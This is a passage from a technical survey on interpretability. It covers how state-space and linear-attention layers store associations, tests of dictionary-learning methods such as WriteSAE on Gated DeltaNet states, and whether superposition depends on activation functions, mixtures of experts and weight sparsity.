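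Networks that behave the same way during a task can have different attractors. Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, trained networks to stay silent for a set time and then respond. Some networks passed through a region where the state changes very slowly, while others followed a limit cycle, a closed loop of states that repeats indefinitely. Both mechanisms made the units fire in sequence and produced the same behaviour during the trial. Lower learning rates favoured the slow region. Requiring the network to be silent for another 30 milliseconds after its response led mostly to limit cycles, although the rest of the task was unchanged. One network switched from the slow region to a limit cycle during training. Running a network past the end of the trial distinguishes the mechanisms, because a limit cycle repeats its sequence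 while a network that used the slow region settles into a constant state.

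## State-space and linear-attention layers: features of a matrix memory

The recurrent layers in current language models are easier to follow than these networks in one respect, because their updates are linear in the state. But their state is a matrix that stores associations between vectors, so a feature could be a stored pair of vectors as well as a direction.

### Writing, decaying and erasing

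A head in such a layer keeps a matrix $S_t$ with $d_k$ rows and $d_v$ columns. As in attention, the layer computes a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$ from each token. In linear attention, the simplest design, the token adds an outer product to the state and the query reads the result:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t^\top q_t .$$

The outer product of the key $(1, 0)$ and the value $(2, 5)$ is a matrix whose first row is $(2, 5)$ and whose second row is zero. The query $(1, 0)$ returns $(2, 5)$, the query $(0, 1)$ returns the zero vector, and the query $(0.6, 0.8)$ returns 60% of the value.

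Under this rule, old pairs never fade. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, introduced Mamba-2, which multiplies the state by a number $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1 before each addition:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top .$$

In the earlier notation for state-space layers, $B_t$ is the key, the input is the value and $C_t$ is the query. The decay depends on the current token, as in the original Mamba, but here it weakens every stored pair equally.

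Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, added a way to remove one pair and keep the rest. Their layer, Gated DeltaNet, uses keys of length one and a writing strength $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1:

$$S_t = \alpha_t\left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top\right) S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t\left(v_t - \alpha_t S_{t-1}^\top k_t\right)^\top .$$

In the second form, $\alpha_t S_{t-1}^\top k_t$ is the value the decayed memory returns for the current key. The token therefore writes the difference between the new value and the one already stored. Suppose the memory holds $(2, 0)$ under some key, the same key arrives with the value $(0, 3)$, and there is no decay. Mamba-2's rule leaves the sum $(2, 3)$ under that key, while Gated DeltaNet with $\beta_t = 1$ leaves $(0, 3)$.

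*Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) measured the benefit of subtracting the stored value in models with 1.3 billion parameters. It compared a layer that has separate gates for erasing and writing with a version that kept the gates but never subtracted the stored value. Without the subtraction, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 15.9 to 16.3, but accuracy at finding a long identifier in about 2,000 tokens of text fell from 89.8% to 72.1%.

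Erasing also affects what the size of a trace can represent. If the same key-value pair arrives twice, linear attention returns twice the value, whereas Gated DeltaNet with $\beta_t = 1$ and no decay returns the value once. In *On Subquadratic Architectures*, Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues (2026) expected this to make counting difficult, and Gated DeltaNet did count poorly on sequences 16 times as long as those in training. But Mamba-2, which has no erase term, also failed, and they attribute its failure to using one control for both forgetting and writing.

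These rules also determine whether a trace changes direction over time. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (Liang and Song, 2026) explains that Mamba-2's decay only shrinks a trace, while Mamba-3 also rotates it. In Gated DeltaNet, later keys can change a trace's direction. If a value is stored under the key $(0.6, 0.8)$ and a token with the key $(1, 0)$ arrives with $\beta_t = 1$, the erase term leaves the value stored under $(0, 0.8)$. The original key then retrieves only 64% of the original value, plus 60% of the new token's value.

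### How much the state can hold

Each Gated DeltaNet layer that Young studied has 16 heads, each with a 128-by-128 state, for a total of 262,144 numbers. That is 128 times as many as in a residual stream with 2,048 entries, a common width for models with about a billion parameters.

A head can store far fewer key-value pairs without interference than its state has entries. At most 128 keys can be at right angles to one another in 128 dimensions. Yang and colleagues note that collisions are inevitable beyond that number, so a query for one key also returns parts of the values stored under others. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) suggests, based on a single pair of latents, that Mamba saves room by merging unrelated formatting details.

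Single entries of the state could also be features, in principle. The update rules of Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet have no preferred axes, like attention heads without rotary encoding. But Hatamizadeh and colleagues pass each entry of the queries, keys and values through SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, which creates preferred axes for the reason given earlier. Their layer also decays each row of the state at its own rate, which has the same effect.

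The entries of a layer's state can be hard to interpret even when its axes are privileged. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) examined small Mamba models that had learned to recall pairs from a list. The raw state had no clear interpretation, but projecting it onto the vocabulary approximately recovered the table of keys and values in the text.

### Implicit attention maps

Repeated substitution turns Mamba-2's rule into a weighted sum over earlier tokens:

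$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} \left(\alpha_{s+1}\cdots\alpha_t\right)\left(k_s \cdot q_t\right) v_s .$$

The factor in front of $v_s$ acts as an attention weight. Dao and Gu use this equivalence to compute the layer either as a recurrence or as a form of attention. Unlike softmax weights, these weights can be negative and needn't add up to one, so a head can ignore the past without an attention sink. Gated DeltaNet's weights are similar but also depend on the keys of all tokens in between, since any of those tokens may have erased part of the pair.

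*The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) drew such maps for the original Mamba and found them similar to those of a Pythia transformer of about the same size. In both models, links between distant tokens appeared in the deeper layers. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) extended the maps to two other recurrent designs, RWKV and Griffin. For the comparison, it took the absolute values of the recurrent models' weights and rescaled them, which hides whether a token adds or subtracts its value. The visual resemblance is therefore weak evidence that the layers compute the same thing.

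The maps are also hard to use by hand. The original Mamba has a separate map for every channel, and *LaTIM* (2025) gives the example of a model with 48 layers of 1,024 channels, which produces about 49,000 maps for one text. Mamba-2 has one map per head. Even a readable map only shows which tokens' values reach the output, not what properties those values represent.

### Three sites in one layer

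Suppose a model reads "Marie comes from Lyon" and stores a pair that links Marie to French. A researcher could look for this feature in the residual stream, the full state, or the write that stored it.

The residual stream at a later token contains Marie's nationality only if a query has retrieved it from the state. If the next sentence is about the weather, a dictionary trained on the residual stream may find no trace of her nationality, even though the state still stores it. This fits the earlier finding that Mamba-2's state reveals intermediate concepts better than its residual stream does.

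The full state stores the layer's entire memory as a sum over many tokens. An ordinary sparse autoencoder can treat this matrix as one vector, so each atom for a 128-by-128 state has 16,384 numbers and can combine the writes of many tokens. The state may also contain key-value pairs that no later query retrieves, so the network represents them without using them.

A single write happens at one token and takes the form of one outer product. This is true even in Gated DeltaNet, where the second form of the rule combines the erasure and the addition into one outer product. But some properties, such as the balance of positive and negative words in a review, emerge only from many writes and can't be seen in one. A single write also doesn't show whether a later token erased the pair.

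All three sites also leave out part of the mechanism. To associate "mango" with the next token, "wood", the layer must pair a key from one position with a value from the next. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* found that a short convolution before the state update does this by shifting the keys one position. Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, tested the convolution in models with about 29,000 parameters that had to recall 32 pairs. Adding it raised accuracy from 0.15 to 0.59 in a version of Mamba-2 and from 0.52 to 0.98 in Gated DeltaNet. A higher learning rate brought Gated DeltaNet to 0.87 without the convolution, so part of its gain depends on training, but the same tuning barely helped Mamba-2.

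### WriteSAE: swapping one write for an atom

Young's method, WriteSAE, combines the last two sites by training a dictionary on full states and testing its atoms on single writes. The main experiments used Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small hybrid model.

1. Run 5,000 web passages through the model, collect the states of a head and subtract their average.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 latents to rebuild these states, using the 32 most active latents each time. Every atom is an outer product $a_i b_i^\top$, which takes 256 numbers instead of 16,384.
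3. At a position where latents are active, choose the most active one. Subtract the model's own $\beta_t k_t v_t^\top$ from the state and add the atom, multiplied by the latent's activity.
4. Run the rest of the model and measure how far its predictions have moved from the originals. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.

The swap replaces only the new pair, so any erasure by the token still happens. For comparison, Young either deleted the new pair or replaced it with a random outer product multiplied by the same activity. The table gives median divergences for one head in each of three layers.

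| Layer | Learned atom | Deletion | Random atom | Learned atom better than deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |

The learned atom did better than deletion at 92.4% of the 4,851 positions. The atoms therefore capture something about the writes that affects the model's output, but deletion is a weak baseline. In layers 1 and 17, the median divergence with the atom was about 70% of the divergence after deletion. In layer 9, where the atoms worked best, swapping in an atom still changed the model's most likely next token about 40% of the time, compared with roughly two-thirds for deletion.

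An atom's resemblance to the write it replaced did not predict how well the replacement worked. Young divided the 316 latents in use on one head into 222 whose atoms pointed somewhat towards the model's own writes and 94 whose atoms did not. In a test on 87 of these latents, substituting the atom worked better than deleting the write at similar rates in the two groups, 91.4% and 89.0%.

The atoms' special shape was not essential either. Young also trained an ordinary autoencoder on the flattened state and used the outer product closest to its reconstruction. On Gated DeltaNet, this beat deletion 91.4% of the time, compared with 91.3% for WriteSAE on the same positions.

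### What an atom does to the output

Young also gives a formula for how an atom changes the model's logit for a token. The printed version appears to swap the atom's two factors, so deriving the formula from the matrix shapes is safer.

With the state as defined above, $a$ has $d_k$ entries and belongs to the key side, while $b$ has $d_v$ entries and belongs to the value side. Suppose we add $\varepsilon\, a b^\top$ to the state at time $t_0$. Later tokens add the same pairs as before, so the difference from the unmodified state is

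$$\delta S_t = \varepsilon\,(P a)\, b^\top, \qquad P = \prod_{s=t_0+1}^{t} \alpha_s\left(I - \beta_s k_s k_s^\top\right),$$

with later factors on the left. The query then changes the head's output by

$$\delta o_t = \delta S_t^\top q_t = \varepsilon\,(P a \cdot q_t)\, b .$$

If $a$ is nearly at right angles to the later keys, erasing hardly affects it and $Pa \approx G a$, where $G$ is the product of the decays. Let $J$ be a linear approximation to everything between the head's output and the final residual stream, and let $u$ be the vector that the model uses to score the token. Then

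$$\Delta \text{logit} \approx \varepsilon\, G\,(a \cdot q_t)\,(u \cdot J b) .$$

The key side determines which queries retrieve the atom, and the value side determines which tokens it promotes. If the memory decays by a factor of 0.95 per token, $G$ is about 0.36 after 20 tokens.

Young writes the model's pair as $k_t v_t^\top$, with the key first, but the printed formula multiplies the atom's second factor by the query and its first factor by the token's vector. That would be correct if the value came first, as it does in Yang and colleagues' layout. The order affects the result. For example, if $G = 0.36$, $a = (1, 0)$, $b = (0, 2)$ and $q_t = (0.5, 0.5)$, an atom of strength one changes the output by $(0, 0.36)$, while swapping the factors gives $(0.36, 0)$. Both factors have 128 entries in this model, so swapping them would not cause a computer to report an error. The mistake may be only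 in the notation.

The reported median $R^2$ is 0.98, but it is unclear how demanding this test was. The main text describes a prediction with no fitted parameters, while the appendix describes fitting a scale factor for each combination of prompt, atom and token. These factors could account for most of what the formula is supposed to predict.

In a separate, more informative experiment, Young used the formula to choose directions that should make particular tokens more likely, then added them to the state. The effect had the predicted sign in 84.6% of 2,000 trials, but its predicted and measured sizes had a correlation of only 0.16.

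### Mamba-2's write is an outer product too

On Mamba-2, learned atoms beat deletion at 88.1% of 2,500 positions. Their median cosine similarity to the model's own writes was 0.06, compared with 0.26 in Gated DeltaNet. Young attributes such differences to the rank of the write and describes Mamba-2's write as diagonal.

In Mamba-2, Dao and Gu make the decay a diagonal matrix, a single number times the identity. The write multiplies $B_t$ by the input in each of the head's 64 or 128 channels. The result is an outer product, a matrix with one column per channel, each a multiple of $B_t$. Hartl and colleagues, Hatamizadeh and colleagues, and Boesch and Wee all express the write as an outer product.

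Since both architectures write rank-one matrices, rank can't explain why their atoms differ. The erase term, the gates and key normalisation are possible causes. The 88.1% result is also harder to interpret because Young describes the Mamba-2 atoms as diagonal in one place and lists a rank-one decoder in another.

### Where the replacement test fails

The same method failed in one head of a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, where atoms beat deletion at only 48% of 600 positions, no better than chance. Poor reconstruction was not the reason, since this autoencoder rebuilt the states with less error than the 0.8B model's autoencoder did. Young suggests that rebuilding the state and matching individual writes become different goals in larger models.

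Dictionary atoms failed even more clearly as replacements for writes in a DeltaNet model without decay. Six atoms were almost perfectly aligned with the model's writes (median cosine similarity 0.997), yet atoms from this dictionary beat deletion only 48.3% of the time. One component accounted for 97.8% of the variance in the state. Young argues that without decay, the state reflects the whole accumulated history, so the dictionary learns an average of many writes instead of the one it has to replace.

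These failures concern what the dictionary is trained on. A dictionary trained on states can rebuild them well and still reveal little about what one token wrote. Training on the writes themselves, or penalising a poor match to them, would be more direct. It might not raise the share of individual atoms that recur across training runs, which is currently below 1%.

### Recurrent layers that prepare an attention query

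In hybrid models, a recurrent layer's output can affect the answer by changing which positions a later attention layer attends to. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) traced such a mechanism in Qwen3.5, which uses Gated DeltaNet, and IBM's Granite 4.0, which uses Mamba-2. Each prompt listed eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and the model had to give the value of one key.

In Qwen3.5-9B, one attention layer follows each group of three recurrent layers. When the researchers cut the model off after a chosen layer, its answers stayed at chance until they kept attention layer 19, which they call the reader. They then tested each group of recurrent layers by removing its contribution or swapping in the same group's contribution from another prompt.

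Two groups mattered, for different reasons. Removing the earliest group, called Encode, reduced accuracy from 1.00 to 0.01. Replacing it with a linear map applied separately to each token restored accuracy to 1.00, so its role in this task is simple. But the map was a poor substitute on ordinary text, where it raised perplexity from 10.6 to 44.7.

The group just before the reader, called Address, specifies which entry to look up. Zeng and colleagues took its output at the last token of one prompt and put it into another prompt with the same list but a different question. The model then answered the first prompt's question in 97% to 99% of cases, depending on the format. Transplanting any other group's output had no effect.

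Measuring only accuracy after removing Address would have understated its importance. In the standard format, accuracy stayed at 1.00 even though the reader's attention to the correct entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06, because later attention layers made up for the loss.

When the researchers recomputed the reader's query without Address, the reader chose the correct entry only about half the time. Recomputing the keys without Address did not change its choice. They also copied only the recurrent states of the three Address layers, taken before the last token, from one prompt to another. This redirected the answer in 99% of cases, while copying the input to Address at the last token never did.

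The Address state therefore represents which entry the question is about, and the model uses this information, so it is a feature by the definition used here. It is less clear whether the state represents the entry as "mango" or as "the fourth entry", because both prompts contained the same list in the same order. Transplanting the state between prompts with differently ordered lists would help distinguish the two.

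### Moving a block between architectures

Zeng and colleagues also moved whole Address blocks between models. They fitted linear maps to translate between the models' activations and left the weights unchanged. The table shows the receiving model's accuracy with each substitute for its own block.

| Donor and receiver | Nothing | Linear map only | Donor block without its recurrent part | Full donor block |
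|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B to Granite4.0-1B | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| Granite4.0-1B to Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3.5-9B to Granite4.0-7B | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.94 |
| Granite4.0-7B to Qwen3.5-9B | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.46 |

The middle columns show that the fitted maps did not produce the results by themselves, so a Gated DeltaNet block can replace a Mamba-2 block even though only the Gated DeltaNet block erases. Granite4.0-7B spreads the job over two blocks with an attention layer between them, and the experimenters moved the blocks without that layer, which may explain the weak result in the last row. The intact receiver scored 0.75 in this test, which cut the receiver off after its first reader.

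Larger Qwen3.5 models also spread this function over several blocks. In the 27B model, transplanting any single block failed to redirect the answer, but transplanting five together redirected it in 98% of cases. Removing those five left accuracy at 100%. Testing one block at a time would therefore find nothing in such a model.

### What an analysis of one layer type misses

Studying only the attention layers of these hybrids would reveal the reader head and how its query matches a key. It would not explain how the query was formed, because the information that determines it comes from a recurrent state. Splitting the head's query-key matrix into pairs of latents would show what matched, but not how the model had stored the question.

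Studying only the recurrent layers would be misleading in a different way. A write that records "the question is about mango" promotes "wood" with one list and "steel" with another, because a later attention layer looks up the answer. In the logit formula, $J$ captures this dependence because it changes with the text. The short version that Young prints omits $J$ and compares the atom directly with the token's vector, so it would tend to miss this kind of feature.

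The two methods could be combined. Both studies used Qwen3.5-0.8B, where the Address block is layers 12 to 14, but Young's main tests covered layers 1, 9 and 17. One could train dictionaries on the states of layers 12 to 14 and swap atoms at the word "mango" in the question. If an atom represents the entry to look up, the swap should move the reader's attention to a different entry, and the answer should change with the list.

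## Does superposition depend on the architecture?

Superposition is useful in neuron layers, residual streams and recurrent states because they all have a limited number of dimensions. We expect it partly because of the data and partly because of the architecture, so some architectures might have much less of it than others.

### Four premises

Elhage and colleagues' argument for superposition assumes that the data contain more useful features than the site has dimensions. Whether this is true depends on both the data, which supply the features, and the architecture, which sets the number of dimensions. A recurrent state may be especially short of dimensions because it has to store each feature for several past time steps (temporal superposition). However, nobody has counted the features in a large network, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats superposition in large language models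 as a hypothesis. It also notes that dictionary methods can find interpretable latents even without superposition.

Another premise, that few features are active at once, concerns only the data. For example, language models store information about people who probably appear in fewer than one in a million tokens. Shi and colleagues show why rarity matters using two features, each present with probability $p$, independently and always at strength one. A layer with one dimension can store one of them exactly and drop the other, for an expected squared error of $p$. It can also store them in opposite directions and read them with ReLU. This fails only when both are present, so the expected error is $2p^2$. At $p = 1\%$, the errors are 0.01 and 0.0002. But real features are not independent. If these two always occurred together, sharing the dimension would give an error of $2p$, twice as much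 as dropping one.

Superposition depends partly on whether the architecture has a nonlinearity that can filter out interference. When Elhage and colleagues compressed 20 features into five dimensions, a linear model kept the five most important, however rare the features were. With a ReLU at the output, the model stored more than five once the features were rare enough. The ReLU removes negative interference, and adding a negative constant before it also removes small positive interference.

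A residual stream has no nonlinearity of its own, but the MLPs that read from it do. Superposition also doesn't strictly require a nonlinearity. Shi and colleagues cite a proof that the number of features a single linear readout can handle grows exponentially with the width when the number of simultaneously active features and the permitted error are both fixed. The linear toy model still avoided superposition because its loss adds up the small errors on all the absent features, whereas the proof limits only the largest error.

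The remaining premise is that giving each feature its own dimension would take more computation, and this too depends on the architecture. An ordinary layer computes every neuron on every input, so splitting one polysemantic neuron into four quadruples the computation it requires. Elhage and colleagues themselves raise the objection that models are limited by computation, not by the number of neurons. If a model computed only the neurons that are active on an input, it could replace a polysemantic neuron with several dedicated ones without any extra computation.

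### How much overlap is unavoidable

If $d$ features have directions of length one in $m$ dimensions, with $d > m$, some of the directions must overlap. Shi and colleagues give the minimum total:

$$\sum_{i \ne j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{d(d-m)}{m} .$$

The bound follows from putting all the dot products in a $d$-by-$d$ matrix. Its diagonal entries are all one, so its eigenvalues add up to $d$, and at most $m$ of them are nonzero. If $m$ numbers add up to $d$, their squares add up to at least $d^2/m$. The squared eigenvalues have the same sum as the squared entries of the matrix, so subtracting $d$ for the diagonal gives the bound.

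For five unit vectors in a plane, the squared dot products between different vectors must add up to at least $5 \times 3 / 2 = 7.5$, counting each pair twice. A regular pentagon reaches this minimum. Each vector has a dot product of 0.31 with its two neighbours and $-0.81$ with the other two, so its squared dot products add up to 1.5. When only one feature is active at a time, ReLU removes the negative interference, which leaves about 0.95 of the 7.5.

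In wide layers, the overlap between any two features can be small. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the bound allows a typical dot product as low as 0.03.

The bound assumes that the network stores more than $m$ features at full length, but a trained network can drop features or shorten their directions, so the bound doesn't prove that any trained network uses superposition. It also doesn't limit the error of a nonlinear readout or the loss on the network's task. Because the bound applies equally to every architecture with the same $d$ and $m$, it can't explain a difference between them.

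### Polysemantic neurons and superposition can come apart

As the 45-degree rotation showed earlier, neurons can be polysemantic even when the feature directions are at right angles. Training can produce such neurons even in layers wide enough to give every feature its own direction, as Lecomte and colleagues found in work described by Shi and colleagues. In that work, random starting weights sometimes favoured the same neuron for several features, and a penalty on activity or added noise could then preserve that overlap.

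The reverse case involves two sites, a layer and the neurons that read from it. In the earlier triangle of three features in two dimensions, the directions overlap, so the two-dimensional layer is in superposition. Suppose three ReLU neurons read from this layer, one along each direction. As long as the features occur one at a time, each neuron responds to a single feature, so all three are monosemantic.

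A layer of neurons can't have superposition if each neuron responds to at most one feature, because no two feature directions would share a nonzero entry and all their dot products would be zero. But an architecture can make its neurons easier to label without reducing superposition at the sites between layers.

### Changing the activation function

A 2023 student blog post, *The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models*, repeated the toy experiment with six activation functions at the output. One version compressed 200 equally important features into 20 dimensions and estimated how many features shared each dimension.

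With tanh, the model stored about one feature per dimension, much like a linear model. The inputs were all between 0 and 1, and tanh turns negative interference into negative outputs instead of removing it. With GELU and SiLU, models in a smaller experiment generally placed at most two features on any neuron. Models with sigmoid and SoLU appeared to store nearly 20 features per dimension when features were rare.

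That number can't be a literal count, because 20 features in each of 20 dimensions would make 400, and the data contained only 200. The post probably used the measure of Elhage and colleagues, who add up the squared lengths of the feature directions, assuming that a stored feature has length one. Sigmoid needs large inputs to produce outputs near 0 or 1, which would lengthen the directions and raise the total. The choice of function matters in these toy models, but this measure can't reliably rank the functions.

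SoLU, the softmax linear unit, multiplies each entry of a vector by its softmax weight:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \operatorname{softmax}(x)_i .$$

Anthropic researchers introduced SoLU in 2022 to make the neurons of transformers easier to interpret. It penalises activity spread over several neurons. For example, $(4, 0, 0, 0)$ and $(2.83, 2.83, 0, 0)$ have the same length, but SoLU turns them into $(3.79, 0, 0, 0)$ and $(1.34, 1.34, 0, 0)$, so the second vector ends up half as long as the first.

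The normalisation layer that usually follows SoLU rescales both vectors to the same length, which undoes much of the penalty. The Anthropic researchers found more neurons that seemed interpretable with SoLU, but suspected that it achieved this partly by hiding other features. In the blog post's toy models, SoLU made all the features overlap at every level of sparsity. Those models had to reproduce several independent values at once, a task poorly suited to a function that favours one large entry.

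In *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*, Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025) used SoLU to test how much small image classifiers rely on interference. They added SoLU and a normalisation layer at the end of each block, just before its output joins the residual stream, and trained the networks on CIFAR-10. The table shows how much accuracy fell.

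| Block design | With batch normalisation in the block | With layer normalisation in the block |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted bottleneck (MobileNetV2 and V3) | nearly 50% | 17% |
| ConvNeXt-style | 6% | about 1% |

Hollard and colleagues conclude that the MobileNet designs depend on interference and ConvNeXt does not. But SoLU might also harm some designs for other reasons, such as making them harder to train. Their direct measurements also fit the conclusion poorly. In the original MobileNetV3, most channels were already nearly at right angles to each other, and they overlapped more after SoLU was added.

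### Mixtures of experts

A mixture-of-experts model divides its neurons into blocks called experts, and a router sends each input to only a few of them. For example, Elhage and colleagues note that neurons that respond only to German text don't need to run on French text. Superposition uses neurons to represent other features while their own are absent. A mixture of experts instead avoids computing many of these unused neurons. This reduces the benefit of superposition, so Elhage and colleagues predicted that such models would have less of it.

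In September 2026, Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) is the closest candidate. It trained small autoencoders to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions. One model was dense. The others divided the dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts and used one, two or five experts on each input. The mixtures stored fewer features per dimension than the dense model, and this ratio fell towards one as the number of experts grew. The dense model's reconstruction loss was always lower, by about 0.03 to 0.08, although the gap narrowed with more experts.

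This directly tests whether dividing a fixed number of dimensions among experts reduces superposition. It doesn't test the argument about computation, which assumes that a mixture can have more neurons for the same amount of computation. Here the mixtures had no extra dimensions and used only four or five of their 20 on each input. In other experiments, Chaudhari and colleagues matched the number of active dimensions instead. But those models had only two or three features, so superposition could have fallen simply because adding experts eventually provided a dimension for each one.

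The measure of features per dimension also has a problem. For $E$ experts with $m$ dimensions each, it is

$$\frac{1}{k} \sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e\, \frac{\lVert W^e \rVert_F^2}{m} ,$$

where $k$ is the number of experts active on each input and $\lVert W^e \rVert_F^2$ is the total squared length of the feature directions in expert $e$. The paper describes $p_e$ both as the probability of using an expert and as the expert's average routing weight. The probabilities add up to $k$, but the weights add up to one. If the experimenters used the weights, dividing by $k$ would halve the result for the ten-expert model and cut it to a fifth for the 20-expert model, whatever those models stored. The comparison between the dense model and the four-expert model is safe, because only one expert is active at a time.

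Routing also seems to have limits. Chaudhari and colleagues trained models with 100 features and ten experts of ten dimensions each, enough for every feature to have its own dimension. With ordinary random starting weights, the experts averaged 0.7 features free of superposition, and 461 of the 1,000 experts had none. This is probably because the router assigns whole inputs, so each expert has to handle all the features that occur together in the inputs it receives.

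*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) tests trained language models with probes that predict a concept from a limited number of neurons. In mixture-of-experts models, a single neuron was often almost enough, while probes on dense models did much worse with one neuron. The paper infers that routing reduces superposition. The result suggests that features align better with neurons in the experts, but a layer could have a clean neuron for every concept tested and still store many others along overlapping directions, which these probes wouldn't detect. The prediction therefore has some support in toy models but remains untested in large ones.

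### More neurons, fewer connections

Limiting the number of connections also changes how much a network gives up when it dedicates a neuron to one feature. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) split neurons while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same.

1. Train a small network until it has nearly converged.
2. Replace each neuron with several, and divide the original neuron's inputs among them so that no two share an input.
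3. Copy the output weights to the new neurons, then remove the smallest weights until the total matches the original network.
4. Continue training both networks.

In Kong and colleagues' clearest example, a network with eight neurons had to detect whether at least one of eight conditions held. Each condition required four particular inputs to be on. The researchers split the eight neurons into 16.

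| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 78.7% |
| Split at random | 88.7% |
| Split so that each condition's inputs stay together | 99.4% |

A rough calculation may explain why the random split did less well. If the split divides each neuron's 32 inputs evenly, the four inputs for a given condition stay together only about 10% of the time. Across eight neurons, the chance that at least one new neuron receives all four is about 57%.

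The advantage was largest when there were many conditions and few neurons, as the superposition account predicts. Splitting also helped image classifiers, including one trained together with a convolutional network. But on images, splitting by groups of related inputs was no better than splitting at random, so the method may not have found the network's features.

Kong and colleagues also report that the neurons' weights overlapped less after splitting, and that this went with higher accuracy. Splitting partly guarantees the smaller overlap, because two neurons with no inputs in common have weight vectors at right angles. The accuracy gains are more convincing, especially since a control whose neurons shared inputs generally did worse, even with the same number of neurons and nonzero weights. None of these experiments used a transformer.

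In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights were zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. The circuits they found for simple tasks often consisted of a few neurons and residual-stream coordinates with understandable roles. Making the weights sparser made the models more interpretable but less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remained difficult.

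Weight sparsity also gives the residual stream a privileged basis. A neuron that reads one residual-stream coordinate needs one nonzero weight. If we rotate the stream by 45 degrees in the plane of that coordinate and another, the same neuron needs two. An ordinary transformer can adjust its weights to compensate, but a transformer with a strict limit on nonzero weights may not be able to. Smaller circuits may therefore partly reflect features that align better with the coordinate axes, so circuit size is not a direct measure of superposition.

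Penalising activity is a simpler option. Elhage and colleagues found that it could eliminate superposition in their toy models, although the loss rose. The argument for superposition also depends on the data, because it includes premises about how many features there are and how rare they are. *Understanding AI from the Inside* covers only the architectural half of this argument when it describes superposition as a consequence of permissive architectures, which designers can restrict.

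### Changing the training or the data

Training can also change superposition when the architecture stays the same. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) trained toy models with 20 dimensions and 100 features, 30 strong and 70 weak. Some models were trained with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to increase the model's error. These models dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every level of sparsity tested, while models with ordinary training kept all 100 features at the two highest levels. Researchers who compare two architectures trained by different methods could therefore mistake an effect of the training for an effect of the architecture.

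Correlated data can change the geometry of superposition as well as the amount. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson et al., 2026) shows that when features are correlated, interference can help a network recover them. Suppose two words always occur together, and a one-dimensional layer represents both with the same vector, of length 0.71. When the words occur, each one's readout gets 0.5 from the word itself and 0.5 from the other, for the correct total of 1. This works even with a linear readout. But if one word occurred alone, both readouts would give 0.5.

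To study more realistic correlations, Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders to reconstruct which of the 10,000 most common Wikipedia words appeared in a passage, leaving out words such as prepositions. The directions for the months formed a circle because neighbouring months tend to appear in the same passages. A linear readout explained 98% of the variance in the month features. "December" also helped the model reconstruct "Christmas", while the contributions of all 12 months together nearly cancelled out.

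ReLU still helped remove false positives. In 81% of the passages containing "Beatles", the model reconstructed the word better from the passage than from the word alone. When related words appeared without "Beatles", a negative constant and the ReLU suppressed the false signal. In a model with 800 dimensions, a linear readout could recover the 522 most frequent words to a set standard, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear readout.

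Width and training determined whether the model used the correlations between features or filtered with ReLU. A simpler experiment trained ReLU models on 12 features correlated in a circle. Models with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle, those with six to ten placed them in opposite pairs, and those with 12 gave each feature its own dimension. In the Wikipedia models, related words clustered clearly at 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 but returned with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Using the correlations allows shorter directions than filtering with ReLU, which requires a length of about one for every feature.

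Some circles and maps are unrelated to superposition. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the direction from one American city to another, using each pair of cities only once so that no pair was correlated. The network learned two coordinates that placed the cities on a map. Keeping only the directions that encode these coordinates lowered accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them lowered it to 22%. A circle of weekdays in a language model could therefore come from words that occur together, calculations with dates, or both.

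### Why measurements are hard to compare

The amount of superposition depends on how one reads the features. Shi and colleagues propose measuring it as the number of overlapping features that a given type of readout can recover, within a stated error, divided by the number of dimensions. Two rare features stored in opposite directions on one line give a ratio of two with a ReLU readout. The same representation gives a ratio of zero with a linear readout if the allowed error is less than half the variance.

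Stronger readouts can also slow the growth in required width as more features become active. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear readout needs a width that grows roughly with the square of the number of simultaneously active features. A width roughly proportional to that number is enough for a method that searches for the sparsest explanation of each activation. An analyst who uses the search may therefore recover features that a layer reading the same site linearly cannot.

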